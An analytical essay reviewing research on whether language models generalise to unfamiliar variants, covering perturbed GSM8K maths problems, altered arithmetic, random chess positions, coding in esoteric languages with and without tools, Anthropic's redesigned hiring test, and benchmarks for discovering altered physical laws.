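*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Desi Ivanova and two colleagues, objected to the statistics in *GSM-Symbolic*, which had compared the scores on its 50 new versions of the test with the original score as if the original were exact. Phi-3.5-mini's average across the new versions was 5.9 points below its original score of 88 percent. That average is precise to about half a point, but the original score comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of about 3.3 points. Once the comparison includes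 that uncertainty, the drop is less than two standard errors, and chance becomes a plausible explanation.

Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* responds in an appendix, accepting that its results are not significant under the critics' assumptions but rejecting those assumptions. It argues that somebody should get every version of a question right if they truly understand it and every version wrong if they don't, so random variation between versions would itself be a sign that the model isn't reasoning. It also reports that Gemma 2 9B varied in this way even when only the names changed.

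The reply shows that Gemma's answers were inconsistent, which is a real weakness, but this is a different claim from the original one. A model can make random errors on both old and new versions, and only a drop from old to new suggests that familiarity helped. The later retest by Długosz and colleagues mostly supports the critics, since most of the models it covered showed no significant drop.

### Irrelevant details

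The largest drops in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding an irrelevant detail to the problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because small kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

With such details added, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9 to 63.1 percent and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7 to 18.0 percent. The score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 92.7 to 77.4 percent. Eight worked examples of the same problem without the extra detail made little difference for several models. *GSM-Symbolic* concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, because the problems in their training data rarely contain a number that the solution doesn't use.

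*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) repeated this test on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting details for 945 questions. At first, scores dropped about as much as in the original test. GPT-5.5 then removed every question whose added detail a reasonable solver might use, such as a remark that a player's three-point shots were later reclassified as two-pointers. On the remaining 117 questions, the three models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

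This is good evidence that ambiguous wording caused much of the drop on the new questions, but weaker evidence about the original ones. The language model used as a filter may have removed the details most likely to mislead other language models, and the two models that audited the questions often flagged different ones as ambiguous. With 117 questions, the test could also miss a drop of a few points. Ambiguity does not easily explain some of the original mistakes either. When a problem gave current prices and mentioned that prices had been 10 percent lower the year before, o1-preview calculated the shopper's bill using last year's prices.

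GPT-4o is in both studies, and in the retest its drop nearly disappeared when the details were clearly irrelevant. The original drop of 30 points is therefore not a reliable measure of how badly today's models reason.

### Problems that revise themselves

Xu and colleagues produced variants of GSM8K automatically. Their system turns a word problem into a short Python program, edits the program and runs it to get the new answer. GPT-4o then describes the edit in words. The researchers checked samples by hand and found that between 0 and 6.7 percent of the questions were invalid, depending on the type of edit.

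Most models scored about 95 percent on the original problems. Nearly all of them scored around 10 percent lower when only the numbers changed. The system draws new whole numbers at random, so harder arithmetic may explain part of the drop, as it did in *GSM-Symbolic*.

The harder variants keep the original problem and add a sentence that revises it. For example, a problem might give the number of eggs a woman uses for baking, then end by asking the solver to assume a different number. The solver then has to redo every calculation that depends on that number. Models did much worse on these variants, and the extra step was not the main reason. Average accuracy across all the models was lower on revised three-step problems than on original seven-step ones.

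Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the change itself causes the drop. That seems right, but it doesn't mean the models had memorized the originals. Overriding an earlier statement may be harder than an ordinary step for anyone, and the comparison included no people. As in base 9, examples helped most models, which improved significantly on the variants when the prompt contained solved examples of both original and altered problems. The strongest model on this benchmark was o1, one of the first reasoning models.

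### Altered arithmetic and reasoning models

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes simple calculations such as 15 + 4 = 19 from the solutions to GSM8K problems and changes the rules in nine ways. Under one rule, the plus sign means multiplication. Under another, the solver reverses the digits of each number, does the calculation and reverses the result, so 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1 = 322 and the answer is 223. A program generates new questions for each test, so a model can't have memorized them.

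In one version of the test, the prompt states the rule. In the other, the model has to infer the rule from solved examples alone. A model that ignores the change and uses ordinary arithmetic would still get about 20 percent of the questions right.

| Model | Rule stated, no examples | Rule stated, 512 examples | No rule, 8 examples | No rule, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 96.4% | 73.3% | 87.2% |
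| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% | 76.9% | 40.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7% | 81.8% | 40.8% | 51.1% |

When told the rule, GPT-5 did only slightly better than the older Qwen2.5 until it was also given examples. Its remaining errors may have come partly from ambiguous descriptions. A rule such as "rotate the digits" doesn't specify a direction, which examples would show. GPT-5's score of 96.4 percent with examples suggests that it has little trouble carrying out altered arithmetic once it knows the exact rule.

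The models differ much more when they have to infer the rule. GPT-5 reached 73.3 percent with only eight examples, while neither of the other two got much above 50 percent with 512. Inferring a rule from data is closer to research than applying a stated one. With few examples, the models often used ordinary arithmetic instead of the new rule. With more examples, they made new kinds of mistakes because they applied the new rule incorrectly.

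Extra training in mathematics made Qwen2.5 7B worse at adapting to a changed rule. Given 64 examples without being told the rule, the general version of the model scored 34.7 percent. The version specialized in mathematics scored 20.4 percent, about what it would get by ignoring the change. This fits the view that practice under the usual rules can strengthen a model's habit of applying them as well as its general skill, at least in small models.

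These results can't be compared directly with GPT-4's base-9 scores from 2023, because the tasks and prompts differ. But they suggest that models now lose less accuracy when they are told the changed rule. Working out an unstated rule is now the harder test in arithmetic.

### Unfamiliar chess positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, kept the rules of chess and changed how familiar the positions were. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

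- Familiar positions had each occurred in at least 1,000 games between strong players.
- Intermediate positions came from ten random moves by each side and did not appear in the database of games.
- Unfamiliar positions had the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, often in arrangements that no real game could produce.

Each model received the position as a line of text and had to recommend the best move. This table gives the share of illegal moves:

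| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT rows use a different move notation from the other two rows, so small differences between the two groups mean little. Claude's 72.0 percent includes answers that hit a length limit before giving a move, which happened in 40 percent of the unfamiliar positions. Without those answers, its rate was 54.3 percent.

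Every model made more illegal moves in unfamiliar positions, but reasoning cut GPT-5's rate of illegal moves there from 65.0 to 12.4 percent. The Claude and Gemini results come from the lowest reasoning settings, so they are weak evidence of how either model would play with more reasoning.

The researchers also used the chess engine Stockfish to measure how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move counted as the maximum loss of 1,000. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of 12 per move in familiar positions and 299, roughly the value of a knight or bishop, in unfamiliar ones. Without much reasoning, none of the GPT models chose better moves in unfamiliar positions than a program that picks legal moves at random, even excluding the models' illegal moves.

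Some of this decline occurs because the unfamiliar positions are harder. Leela Chess Zero, a specialized chess program that learned by playing against itself, lost an average of 4 in familiar positions and 54 in unfamiliar ones. That is about a 14-fold increase, compared with about 25-fold for GPT-5. This suggests that GPT-5's drop overstates how much the model depends on familiarity, though the control is imperfect because random arrangements are probably unfamiliar to Leela too.

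Pleiss and colleagues accept that move quality is hard to separate from the difficulty of the position. They put more weight on the illegal moves. They argue that the rules are the same in every position, so a player who knows them should become slower in strange positions but not break the rules.

This argument has a problem because the player to move was in check in 54 percent of the unfamiliar positions but only 0.4 percent of the familiar ones. A player in check may only make a move that ends the check, so many moves that would normally be legal are not. A model that tends to overlook checks will therefore make illegal moves much more often in the unfamiliar positions. In those positions, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves 21.9 percent of the time when it was in check and 0.9 percent when it wasn't.

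For GPT-5 with reasoning, almost the whole increase in illegal moves comes from failing to get out of check, which the familiar positions hardly ever tested. This is a real weakness, because a careful beginner would notice the check, but it is much narrower than a general failure to apply the rules in new situations. The evidence for a general failure is stronger for models without much reasoning. Even when the player was not in check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7 percent in intermediate positions to 51.7 percent in unfamiliar ones.

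Pleiss and colleagues also suggest that current reasoning methods mainly amplify memorization, because the same amount of extra reasoning helped less in unfamiliar positions. GPT-5 wrote about five times as much in unfamiliar positions as in familiar ones, and its average loss fell by 65 percent, compared with 77 percent in familiar ones. But harder problems take more work whatever method the solver uses. The largest relative improvement, 85 percent, also came in the intermediate positions, which did not appear in the database. That is hard to explain if reasoning mainly helps a model recall moves.

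### What still needs a retest

The evidence for models from 2025 and 2026 covers only some of the earlier gaps. Irrelevant details now barely lower scores in the models retested, at least when the details are unambiguous. GPT-5 handles arithmetic well when told how the rules have changed. Models still do worse on unfamiliar chess positions and, by a smaller margin, on the invented documents in *MemoReason*.

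Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Pleiss and colleagues reran the 11 tasks from 2023. The altered arithmetic includes a change of base, but only for the final result, and the chess study did not change the starting position or the rules. Neither study provides evidence about programming with one-based indexing, rotated compasses, altered guitar tunings or reordered alphabets. The scores on those tasks come from GPT-4 and its contemporaries and are a poor guide to how a current reasoning model would do.

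A fair retest would need new variants, ideally with people attempting the same ones. Wu and colleagues published their tasks, prompts and model answers in 2023, and Zhang and colleagues committed to releasing GSM1k by June 2025. Newer models may have trained on both, so a small gap on these tests would prove little.

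## Can models program in languages and instruction sets they have rarely seen?

Instead of changing one detail of Python, such as counting list positions from one rather than zero, researchers can ask for the same program in a language that almost nobody uses. The research group Lossfunk published two studies of this kind in 2026, three months apart. In the first, no model working without tools solved more than 11.2 percent of a set of short problems in any unfamiliar language. In the second, the best model solved almost all of them. The second study gave its models tools, but it also differed in many other ways.

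### Short problems in five odd languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and asked models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which their inventors designed to be strange rather than useful. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a punctuation mark. Befunge-98 programs run in all directions across a grid, and Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda builds everything by applying functions to other functions, and Shakespeare programs read like plays. All five can express any computation, so every problem has a solution in each, but models have probably seen little code in them. GitHub has 684,596 projects tagged as Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

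The easiest problems include adding two numbers and reversing a string, and the hardest are classic exercises such as multiplying matrices. A solution counts only if it passes all six tests. The top models solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, Sharma and Chopra tested five models with five prompting methods. The best results were 11.2 percent in Befunge-98, 6.2 percent in Brainfuck, 2.5 percent in Shakespeare, 1.2 percent in Unlambda and zero in Whitespace. All the problems solved in these languages came from the easiest of four difficulty levels.

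Every prompt included documentation for the language. Adding three solved examples raised the average score by 0.8 points, which is not statistically significant. The most successful method ran each program, showed the model the results and let it revise up to five times.

A short piece of Brainfuck shows why this is hard. The memory is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, with a pointer to the current cell. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` change the cell by one, `,` reads a character and `.` prints one. Commands in square brackets repeat until the current cell is zero. This program adds two digits:

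```
,>,                    read two digits into neighbouring cells
[-<+>]                 add the second cell to the first
++++++[-<-------->]    subtract 48 from the sum
<.                     print the result as a character
```

The third line is there because computers store the character "0" as 48, "1" as 49 and so on. Given the input "34", the program prints 7. It fails if a space separates the digits or the sum is 10 or more. The benchmark's version of this problem has inputs such as "-3 10" and "999 1". A single cell can't hold 1,000, so a correct program has to store each number digit by digit, carry between digits and keep track of minus signs, all without named variables.

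When models failed in Brainfuck, they mostly wrote valid programs that gave the wrong output. These made up 83.9 percent of errors in that language on the March project page for *EsoLang-Bench*. In Whitespace and Unlambda, models mostly failed to write anything that the interpreter (the program that runs the code) would accept. Sharma and Chopra suggest that some exposure to a language teaches a model its syntax but not how to use it, and that with less exposure the model doesn't learn the syntax either.

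The paper's own counts fit this explanation poorly. Befunge-98 has fewer tagged projects than Whitespace (86 versus 125), yet models scored highest in Befunge-98 and lowest in Whitespace. The design of the languages probably matters too. Befunge-98 has one command that reads a whole number and another that prints one, while a Brainfuck programmer has to write code for both.

The score of zero in Whitespace is particularly weak evidence about reasoning. According to the paper's appendix, the three solved examples in the prompts came from the benchmark itself, although the main text describes them as revealing no solutions to test problems. If the appendix is right, models failed even where they only had to copy an answer. They often added English text or formatting despite instructions to output nothing visible. Whitespace's rules ignore visible characters, but according to the paper, its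 interpreter rejects any program that contains them. This suggests that models had trouble producing invisible text in the required form, whether or not they understood the problems.

There is also some doubt about which models produced the scores. An earlier version of the paper lists GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. The May 2026 revision lists GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, but every score in the two main results tables is unchanged. The three newer models are unlikely to have matched every earlier score by chance.

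### The same problems with tools

The follow-up came out in June. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same 80 problems to six agents. The agents could edit files, run programs as often as they liked and submit up to three solutions per problem to hidden tests. These are the percentages they solved:

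| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

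"xhigh" is a setting that makes GPT-5.4 reason at length. When the researchers repeated each session twice, no agent's score in any language varied by more than two problems. The agents' scores differ much more here than on SWE-bench Verified, the set of Python bug fixes that OpenAI stopped reporting. On that benchmark, the same six agents are within 6.6 points of each other, and Kimi K2.5 scores higher than GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku.

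In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the code instead of writing it directly. Opus wrote its first three Brainfuck solutions by hand, the longest 115 bytes. Its handwritten program for the fourth problem, adding two integers, was 1,884 bytes long and failed. Opus then wrote a small Python library that tracks the pointer, gives each cell a purpose and stores numbers as rows of decimal digits. Opus could now write an instruction such as "copy this cell to that one", and the library would translate it into Brainfuck. The generated program was 24,500 bytes long and passed all six tests. Opus reused the library for later problems.

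### What changed between the two studies

It is tempting to credit the jump to tools, but the two protocols differ in many ways:

| | EsoLang-Bench, May revision | June study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.4 xhigh, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 xhigh and mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5 |
| Languages | Five | Four, without Unlambda, whose interpreter was slow |
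| Software | Direct access to the model, no tools | Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, with a command line and file editor |
| Test runs | None, or up to five rounds of feedback | Unlimited |
| Feedback | Inputs, expected outputs and actual outputs of the scoring tests | Full output on the agent's own tests, but only pass or fail results on the hidden ones |
| Scored attempts | One, or up to six with feedback | Up to three |
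| Memory | Each problem separate | One session for all 80 problems, with files kept throughout |
| Output limit | 32,000 tokens per response | 32,000 tokens per turn, with unlimited time |
| Instructions | Output only code | Test thoroughly and use all three submissions before moving on |
| Language guide | Documentation, plus three solved examples in one condition | A different reference card |
| Randomness of output | Low | Default setting of each product |

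The first protocol was more generous in one respect, because its feedback revealed the tests used for scoring.

Much of the improvement must come from newer models, unlimited test runs or something else in the June protocol, because access to an interpreter can't explain it alone. The earlier version of *EsoLang-Bench* also tested two agents that had an interpreter. OpenAI's Codex, which had at most five attempts per problem, solved 13.8 percent of the Brainfuck problems, and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 solved 12.5 percent.

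The choice of agent software matters little. When Sharma and colleagues moved Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to OpenCode, each solved only one or two fewer problems per language.

### Banning the generators

To measure how much the generators helped, the researchers banned generators and had the two strongest agents write the target language directly. In Brainfuck, the number of problems solved out of 80 fell from 64 to 27 for Opus and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. Both also solved far fewer problems in Befunge-98.

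Even without generators, GPT-5.4 did far better than in the first study, where it solved at most five Brainfuck problems. If both studies used the same model, the other changes added 24 problems to its score, and allowing generators added another 50.

Some of those 50 may be due to the command line rather than the generators. The researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' command line, which also stopped them from writing scripts to check their programs on many inputs. A cleaner test would have kept the command line and rejected only generated code, though that would have been harder to enforce.

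It is unclear how the ban on generators affected performance in Whitespace. According to Sharma and colleagues' project page, the agents solved Whitespace problems without generators and the ban barely affected them. But the paper's appendix reports that Opus wrote an 84-line generator before the first Whitespace problem and used it from then on. The appendix also notes that ordinary text editing tends to corrupt Whitespace programs. A script that writes the spaces and tabs would avoid that problem, which may be why Whitespace had the lowest scores in the first study and the highest in the second.

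Generators written in other familiar languages worked nearly as well as those in Python. In Brainfuck, Opus solved 63 problems with JavaScript generators and 55 with Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust.

### Advice, code and extra attempts

The next experiment asked whether weaker agents lacked the idea or the ability to carry it out. One version of the prompt explained the strategy in detail. It told the agent to treat Python as a compiler, plan the memory layout first, store numbers as decimal digits and fix the generator instead of its output. Another version added working helper code, taken mainly from Opus's sessions, with no solutions to the problems. The table gives the number solved out of 80:

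| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Helper code improved the results of two of the three agents a great deal, while advice barely helped. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these two agents mainly had trouble building the tools they needed, rather than thinking of them. The Brainfuck results support this, although the helper code came from sessions on the same 80 problems and so suited those problems unusually well.

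The Befunge-98 results need a different explanation. The extra code was only a simulator, with no tools for generating programs, and the agents could already run Befunge-98 without it. GPT-5.4 mini still rose from 15 to 64. Perhaps being able to call a simulator from its own scripts made thorough testing easier, but the study doesn't establish this.

More test runs helped only some agents. Each agent worked with limits of 3, 5, 15 and 30 runs per problem, and with no limit. As the limit rose, Opus solved more problems in both languages, but Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98. Haiku solved about four problems at every limit.

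Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half the output that Sonnet used, so its advantage did not come simply from writing more. Once Opus had a working library, it needed little output for each further problem.

### Does a generator evade the test?

One view is that the generator defeats the purpose of the exercise. The agent thinks in Python, where the models already solve these problems, and a program translates the result. This doesn't show that the agent can think in Brainfuck, just as calling a conversion function doesn't show that it can add in base 9. On this view, the score under the ban, about a third of the problems solved, is the better measure of how well a model handles the language itself.

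Sharma and colleagues see the generator as the adaptation they were looking for, because their prompt did not suggest it and the agents had to make it work. In one recorded session, which had looser rules about returning to skipped problems, Opus's first generator for adding two integers passed only two of six tests. Opus worked out that large and negative numbers were breaking it and rewrote it to store digits separately, and the new version passed all six. A much later problem was to compute the least common multiple of two numbers. Opus set out to combine its existing code for multiplication and for the greatest common divisor, dividing before multiplying to keep the numbers small. When its memory layout became unmanageable, it switched to a simpler division method, repeated subtraction.

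This is proposing, testing and revising, and researchers are free to use tools, so the generator should count as evidence of research ability. A large part of research is turning an unfamiliar problem into one that a known method can solve, as in the unit distance proof, which uses number fields.

But the advice experiment weakens the claim that finding the strategy is the crucial skill. Sonnet solved 12 Brainfuck problems after receiving the strategy in writing, the same number as before. It lacked the ability to turn the strategy into reliable code. That ability is valuable in AI development, but it is closer to engineering than to having original ideas.

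The task is also easier than research in ways that suit this approach. Every problem has a known algorithm, and running a program in the interpreter shows within seconds whether it works. Researchers often have neither a known method nor such quick feedback.

The languages are rare but not new, so agents could also draw on Brainfuck code they remembered. The reference cards gave them more to draw on, since they included ready-made patterns for common operations. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the languages are absent from the training data, and they propose inventing a new language as a stricter test.

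### Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic faced a similar problem when its models began to beat its job applicants. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026), Tristan Hume describes how he redesigned a test for performance engineers, who make programs run faster on specialized AI chips. Over 1,000 candidates had taken the test since early 2024. They had four hours to speed up a slow program for a simulated chip and could use AI assistance.

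Hume had built the test to resemble the job, so candidates had to understand an existing system, find a bug, decide which of several optimizations to try and perhaps write their own debugging tools. The test showed early promise, as the top scorer in the first batch of applicants soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch.

In 2025 Claude Opus 4 produced a faster program than almost any applicant had managed in four hours. Hume found where the model began to struggle, made that the new starting point and cut the time limit to two hours. The revised test worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour.

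Opus 4.5 then stopped because it concluded, as most human candidates do, that the chip's memory speed made further progress impossible. Hume told it what speed was achievable, and it found the trick that gets around the limit. That hint mattered, since knowing that a better solution exists is a reason to keep looking. After two hours, Opus 4.5 had matched the best human result, which came from a candidate who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model. Hume reports that Opus 4.5 also beat people in two hours in a separate system that gave it more computing power. With unlimited time, the best human solution was still substantially faster than anything Claude had produced.

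Hume first tried another realistic problem, based on a difficult optimization from his own work: rearranging a table of data without making accesses to the chip's memory hold each other up. Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by rearranging the whole computation, which Hume hadn't thought of doing. He changed the problem to rule this out, but the model solved that version too when given a longer thinking budget.

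Hume's explanation is that Claude had plenty of training data to draw on, because engineers on many platforms have struggled with this kind of problem. That is plausible for the final solution, which used known tricks for avoiding memory conflicts, but less obviously true of the first, which surprised an expert in the field. Hume had no way to tell which parts the model remembered.

Hume then gave up on realism and wrote a set of puzzles with a tiny instruction set, each to be solved in as few instructions as possible. He drew on programming puzzle games, in which a chip may hold only about ten instructions and one or two stored values. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried. After he had written more, colleagues who knew the problem less well than he did could still outperform the model. Hume also says that candidates' early scores matched the quality of their past work.

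These results come without figures, and they can't show that unfamiliarity stopped Claude. Finding the shortest possible program is hard in any language, and Hume had no equally difficult version of the puzzles in an ordinary instruction set for comparison.

The scoring rule blocks the strategy that worked so well in Brainfuck, because the shortest program wins and the generator used there needs 24,500 bytes to add two integers. A model could still write a program that searches for short solutions, and the rules encourage this. Candidates get no debugging tools, and Hume considers deciding whether to build some part of the test.

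The new test covers less of the job than the original did. Hume describes his team's current work as difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that they are correct and simplifying code that Claude has written. Short, independent puzzles involve little of this. He regrets losing the original's depth, but writes that the replacement "works because it simulates novel work."

The comparison with people covers only Claude Opus 4.5, and Hume himself wondered how long the test would last. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 the following month. Opus 4.5 is now about a year old, so its failure is a poor guide to how current models would do on the puzzles.

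## Can models discover physical laws that differ from the textbook ones?

In most of the tests so far, the researchers stated the changed rule or supplied the data. An agent in a simulated world with altered physics usually starts with neither. It has to choose experiments, read the measurements, form a hypothesis and revise it when a prediction fails, which is much closer to research than doing addition in base 9.

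The strongest models of late 2026 can often predict how a world with altered physical laws will behave. They are much less reliable at finding the exact laws, and they rarely find them when nobody tells them to look.

### Altered equations in NewtonBench

Tianshi Zheng and colleagues established this approach in October 2025 with NewtonBench, a set of 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics. They altered textbook laws, for example by making gravity weaken with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) explains that the alterations keep the units consistent, and that the agent chooses its own experiments and has to recover the hidden formula. The law stands alone in some tasks, but in others, according to *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), it is part of a larger system with other equations that the agent already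 knows.

Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *DiscoverPhysics* that frontier models got roughly 30 percent of NewtonBench's complex tasks right, and about half as many when the measurements were slightly noisy. But the tasks leave out an important part of research. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that the agent knows from the start which variables matter. Wiemann and colleagues argue that real breakthroughs often depend on identifying those variables or noticing something hidden, and they designed their own benchmark to test this.

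### One world, from first experiment to score

*DiscoverPhysics* has 22 simulated worlds of moving particles, each with its own force law. In the oscillator world, one particle sits at the center of a plane and acts on a second particle that can move. At distance $r$ and time $t$, the second particle's outward acceleration is

$$a = -\frac{5}{2\pi}\cdot\frac{p_1}{p_2}\cdot\frac{\cos(\pi t/2)}{r}$$

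where $p_1$ is the strength of the source and $p_2$ is the moving particle's inertia. Because of the cosine, the force switches between attraction and repulsion in a cycle of four time units.

The agent doesn't know the law, only that physics here may differ from ours. It can set $p_1$, $p_2$, the starting position and velocity, and the measurement times. It has up to 16 rounds of experiments, and the positions it receives contain about 5 percent noise.

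In one successful run, Claude Opus 4.7 first tested a wide range of positions and times and noticed that the particle's velocity rose and fell. In the second round, it measured over much longer times to find the frequency. In the third, it concluded that the force itself changes with time, wrote down a candidate law and used a fitting tool to estimate the constants. In the fourth, it checked the fit and submitted its answer.

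Another Opus run started the same way but failed. The force seemed to fall off as $1/r$, and Opus then measured only at very short times. The cosine drops by only about 1 percent during the first tenth of a time unit, so these experiments could hardly contradict the hypothesis. A request to the fitting tool returned an error. Opus then measured at even shorter times, became confident and submitted a law without the oscillation, with 11 rounds unused.

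Each submission consists of a short explanation and a Python function. The software fits the function's constants to the agent's data, then predicts the paths of particles that the agent never saw. A submission passes if the squared error is below 10 percent of the variance in those paths and the explanation scores at least 9 out of 10 when Claude Opus 4.6 grades it against a human-written rubric. In one oscillator run, GPT-5.5 gave the strength of the force as 0.8 (the true value is 5/2π, or 0.796) and the cycle as four time units. Its predictions were almost perfect, and its explanation got full marks.

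### Where the agents fail

Wiemann and colleagues ran eleven models five times in each world:

| Model | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
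| Four others | 0% | 0% |

According to the paper's summary, the strongest agents pass half of the worlds, but this counts the best of five attempts at each. A scientist cannot check five theories against a known answer to pick the right one, so the pass rate on a single attempt, about a quarter, is more informative.

Both leading models did better when they chose the particles' starting positions than when the software chose them at random. The open-source models did about equally well either way, which suggests that they gained little from designing their own experiments.

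The hardest worlds contain something hidden. In one, 30 background particles belong to three types with different strengths, one of them repulsive. In all ten of their runs, the two leading models submitted a law with the same strength for every particle. In two of these runs, Opus had used the data to work out different strengths, then discarded them as overfitting. Another world contains ten invisible sources of gravity. Opus once measured an acceleration there 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could explain, and attributed it to noise and chaotic close encounters. No model proposed invisible matter in any run. The models failed to connect a known idea to the evidence, since dark matter is one of the best-known ideas in physics.

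Some of the recorded failures have little to do with discovery. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, four of five GPT-5.5 runs found the correct law but failed because a test particle passed through the source, where the force becomes infinite and their code broke down. Such problems were the main cause of eight of GPT-5.5's 20 prediction failures on the 11 public worlds. Opus failed more often because its experiments couldn't distinguish between rival hypotheses. Opus 4.7 categorized the failures, including its own, so the exact counts may be somewhat unreliable.

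Grading the explanations causes problems too. In one world the force comes from a fractional Laplacian, a variant of the operator that physicists use to derive gravity from its sources. Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law that predicted the test paths almost perfectly, but the judge gave it 5 out of 10 for missing the fractional operator. In two dimensions, the half-power version of this operator produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a strength of 1/2π, or about 0.16, which matches Qwen3.5's estimate. If the world uses the half-power version, as these numbers suggest, the model found the right law and lost marks for not naming the operator.

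### Original and altered laws behind one interface

*DiscoverPhysics* has no default version of each world, so it can't show how much an unfamiliar law lowers the score. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison. It uses 20 classical relations, such as Coulomb's law, and 24 relations from journal papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the models' reported knowledge cutoffs. Each relation has an original and an altered version with the same inputs, ranges and instruments. For example, the period of a real pendulum depends on its length but not on its mass. The listed changes make the period depend on mass, apply a further power, and add an interaction between length and mass.

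The agent works under one of three conditions: it gets no data and has to rely on prior knowledge, it gets four observations that the researchers chose in advance, or it runs its own experiments until it is confident. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Astra when it had to find the relation without any candidate formulas. The first number in each cell is the percentage of runs in which every prediction fell within a set tolerance. The second is the percentage that also gave the exact formula.

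| | Classical, original | Classical, altered | Recent, original | Recent, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data | 56.7 / 36.7 | 0 / 0 | 23.6 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Four preset observations | 100 / 66.7 | 20.0 / 0 | 90.3 / 20.8 | 41.7 / 9.7 |
| Self-chosen experiments | 100 / 63.3 | 95.0 / 1.7 | 100 / 19.4 | 98.6 / 16.7 |

Astra's prior knowledge helped only with the original laws. With four observations, its predictions for classical laws scored 80 points higher on the original versions than on the altered ones. The gap shrank to 5 points when Astra could run its own experiments. Astra, the strongest model, therefore follows evidence against a familiar law if it can collect enough.

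Results from a simpler setting support this. When Astra received a formula combining the original and altered relations and had to determine which one applied, its predictions for the altered classical laws were right in every run with data. Weaker models kept using the familiar law more often. With four observations and the same kind of formula, Qwen3.7 Plus succeeded on 86.7 percent of the original classical laws and 40.0 percent of the altered ones.

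Zhao and colleagues conclude that knowing the familiar law hurts models when the law changes. That is probably true of the weaker models, but Astra's low scores with four observations likely have another cause: altered laws often contain terms that the originals lack, such as an extra cubic term in Hooke's law for springs, and four measurements may not be enough to determine them. The results on relations from recent papers support this explanation. Astra had probably never seen these relations, and it never gave the exact formula without data, so it had no memorized law to interfere. Its success rate still fell by more than half on the altered versions.

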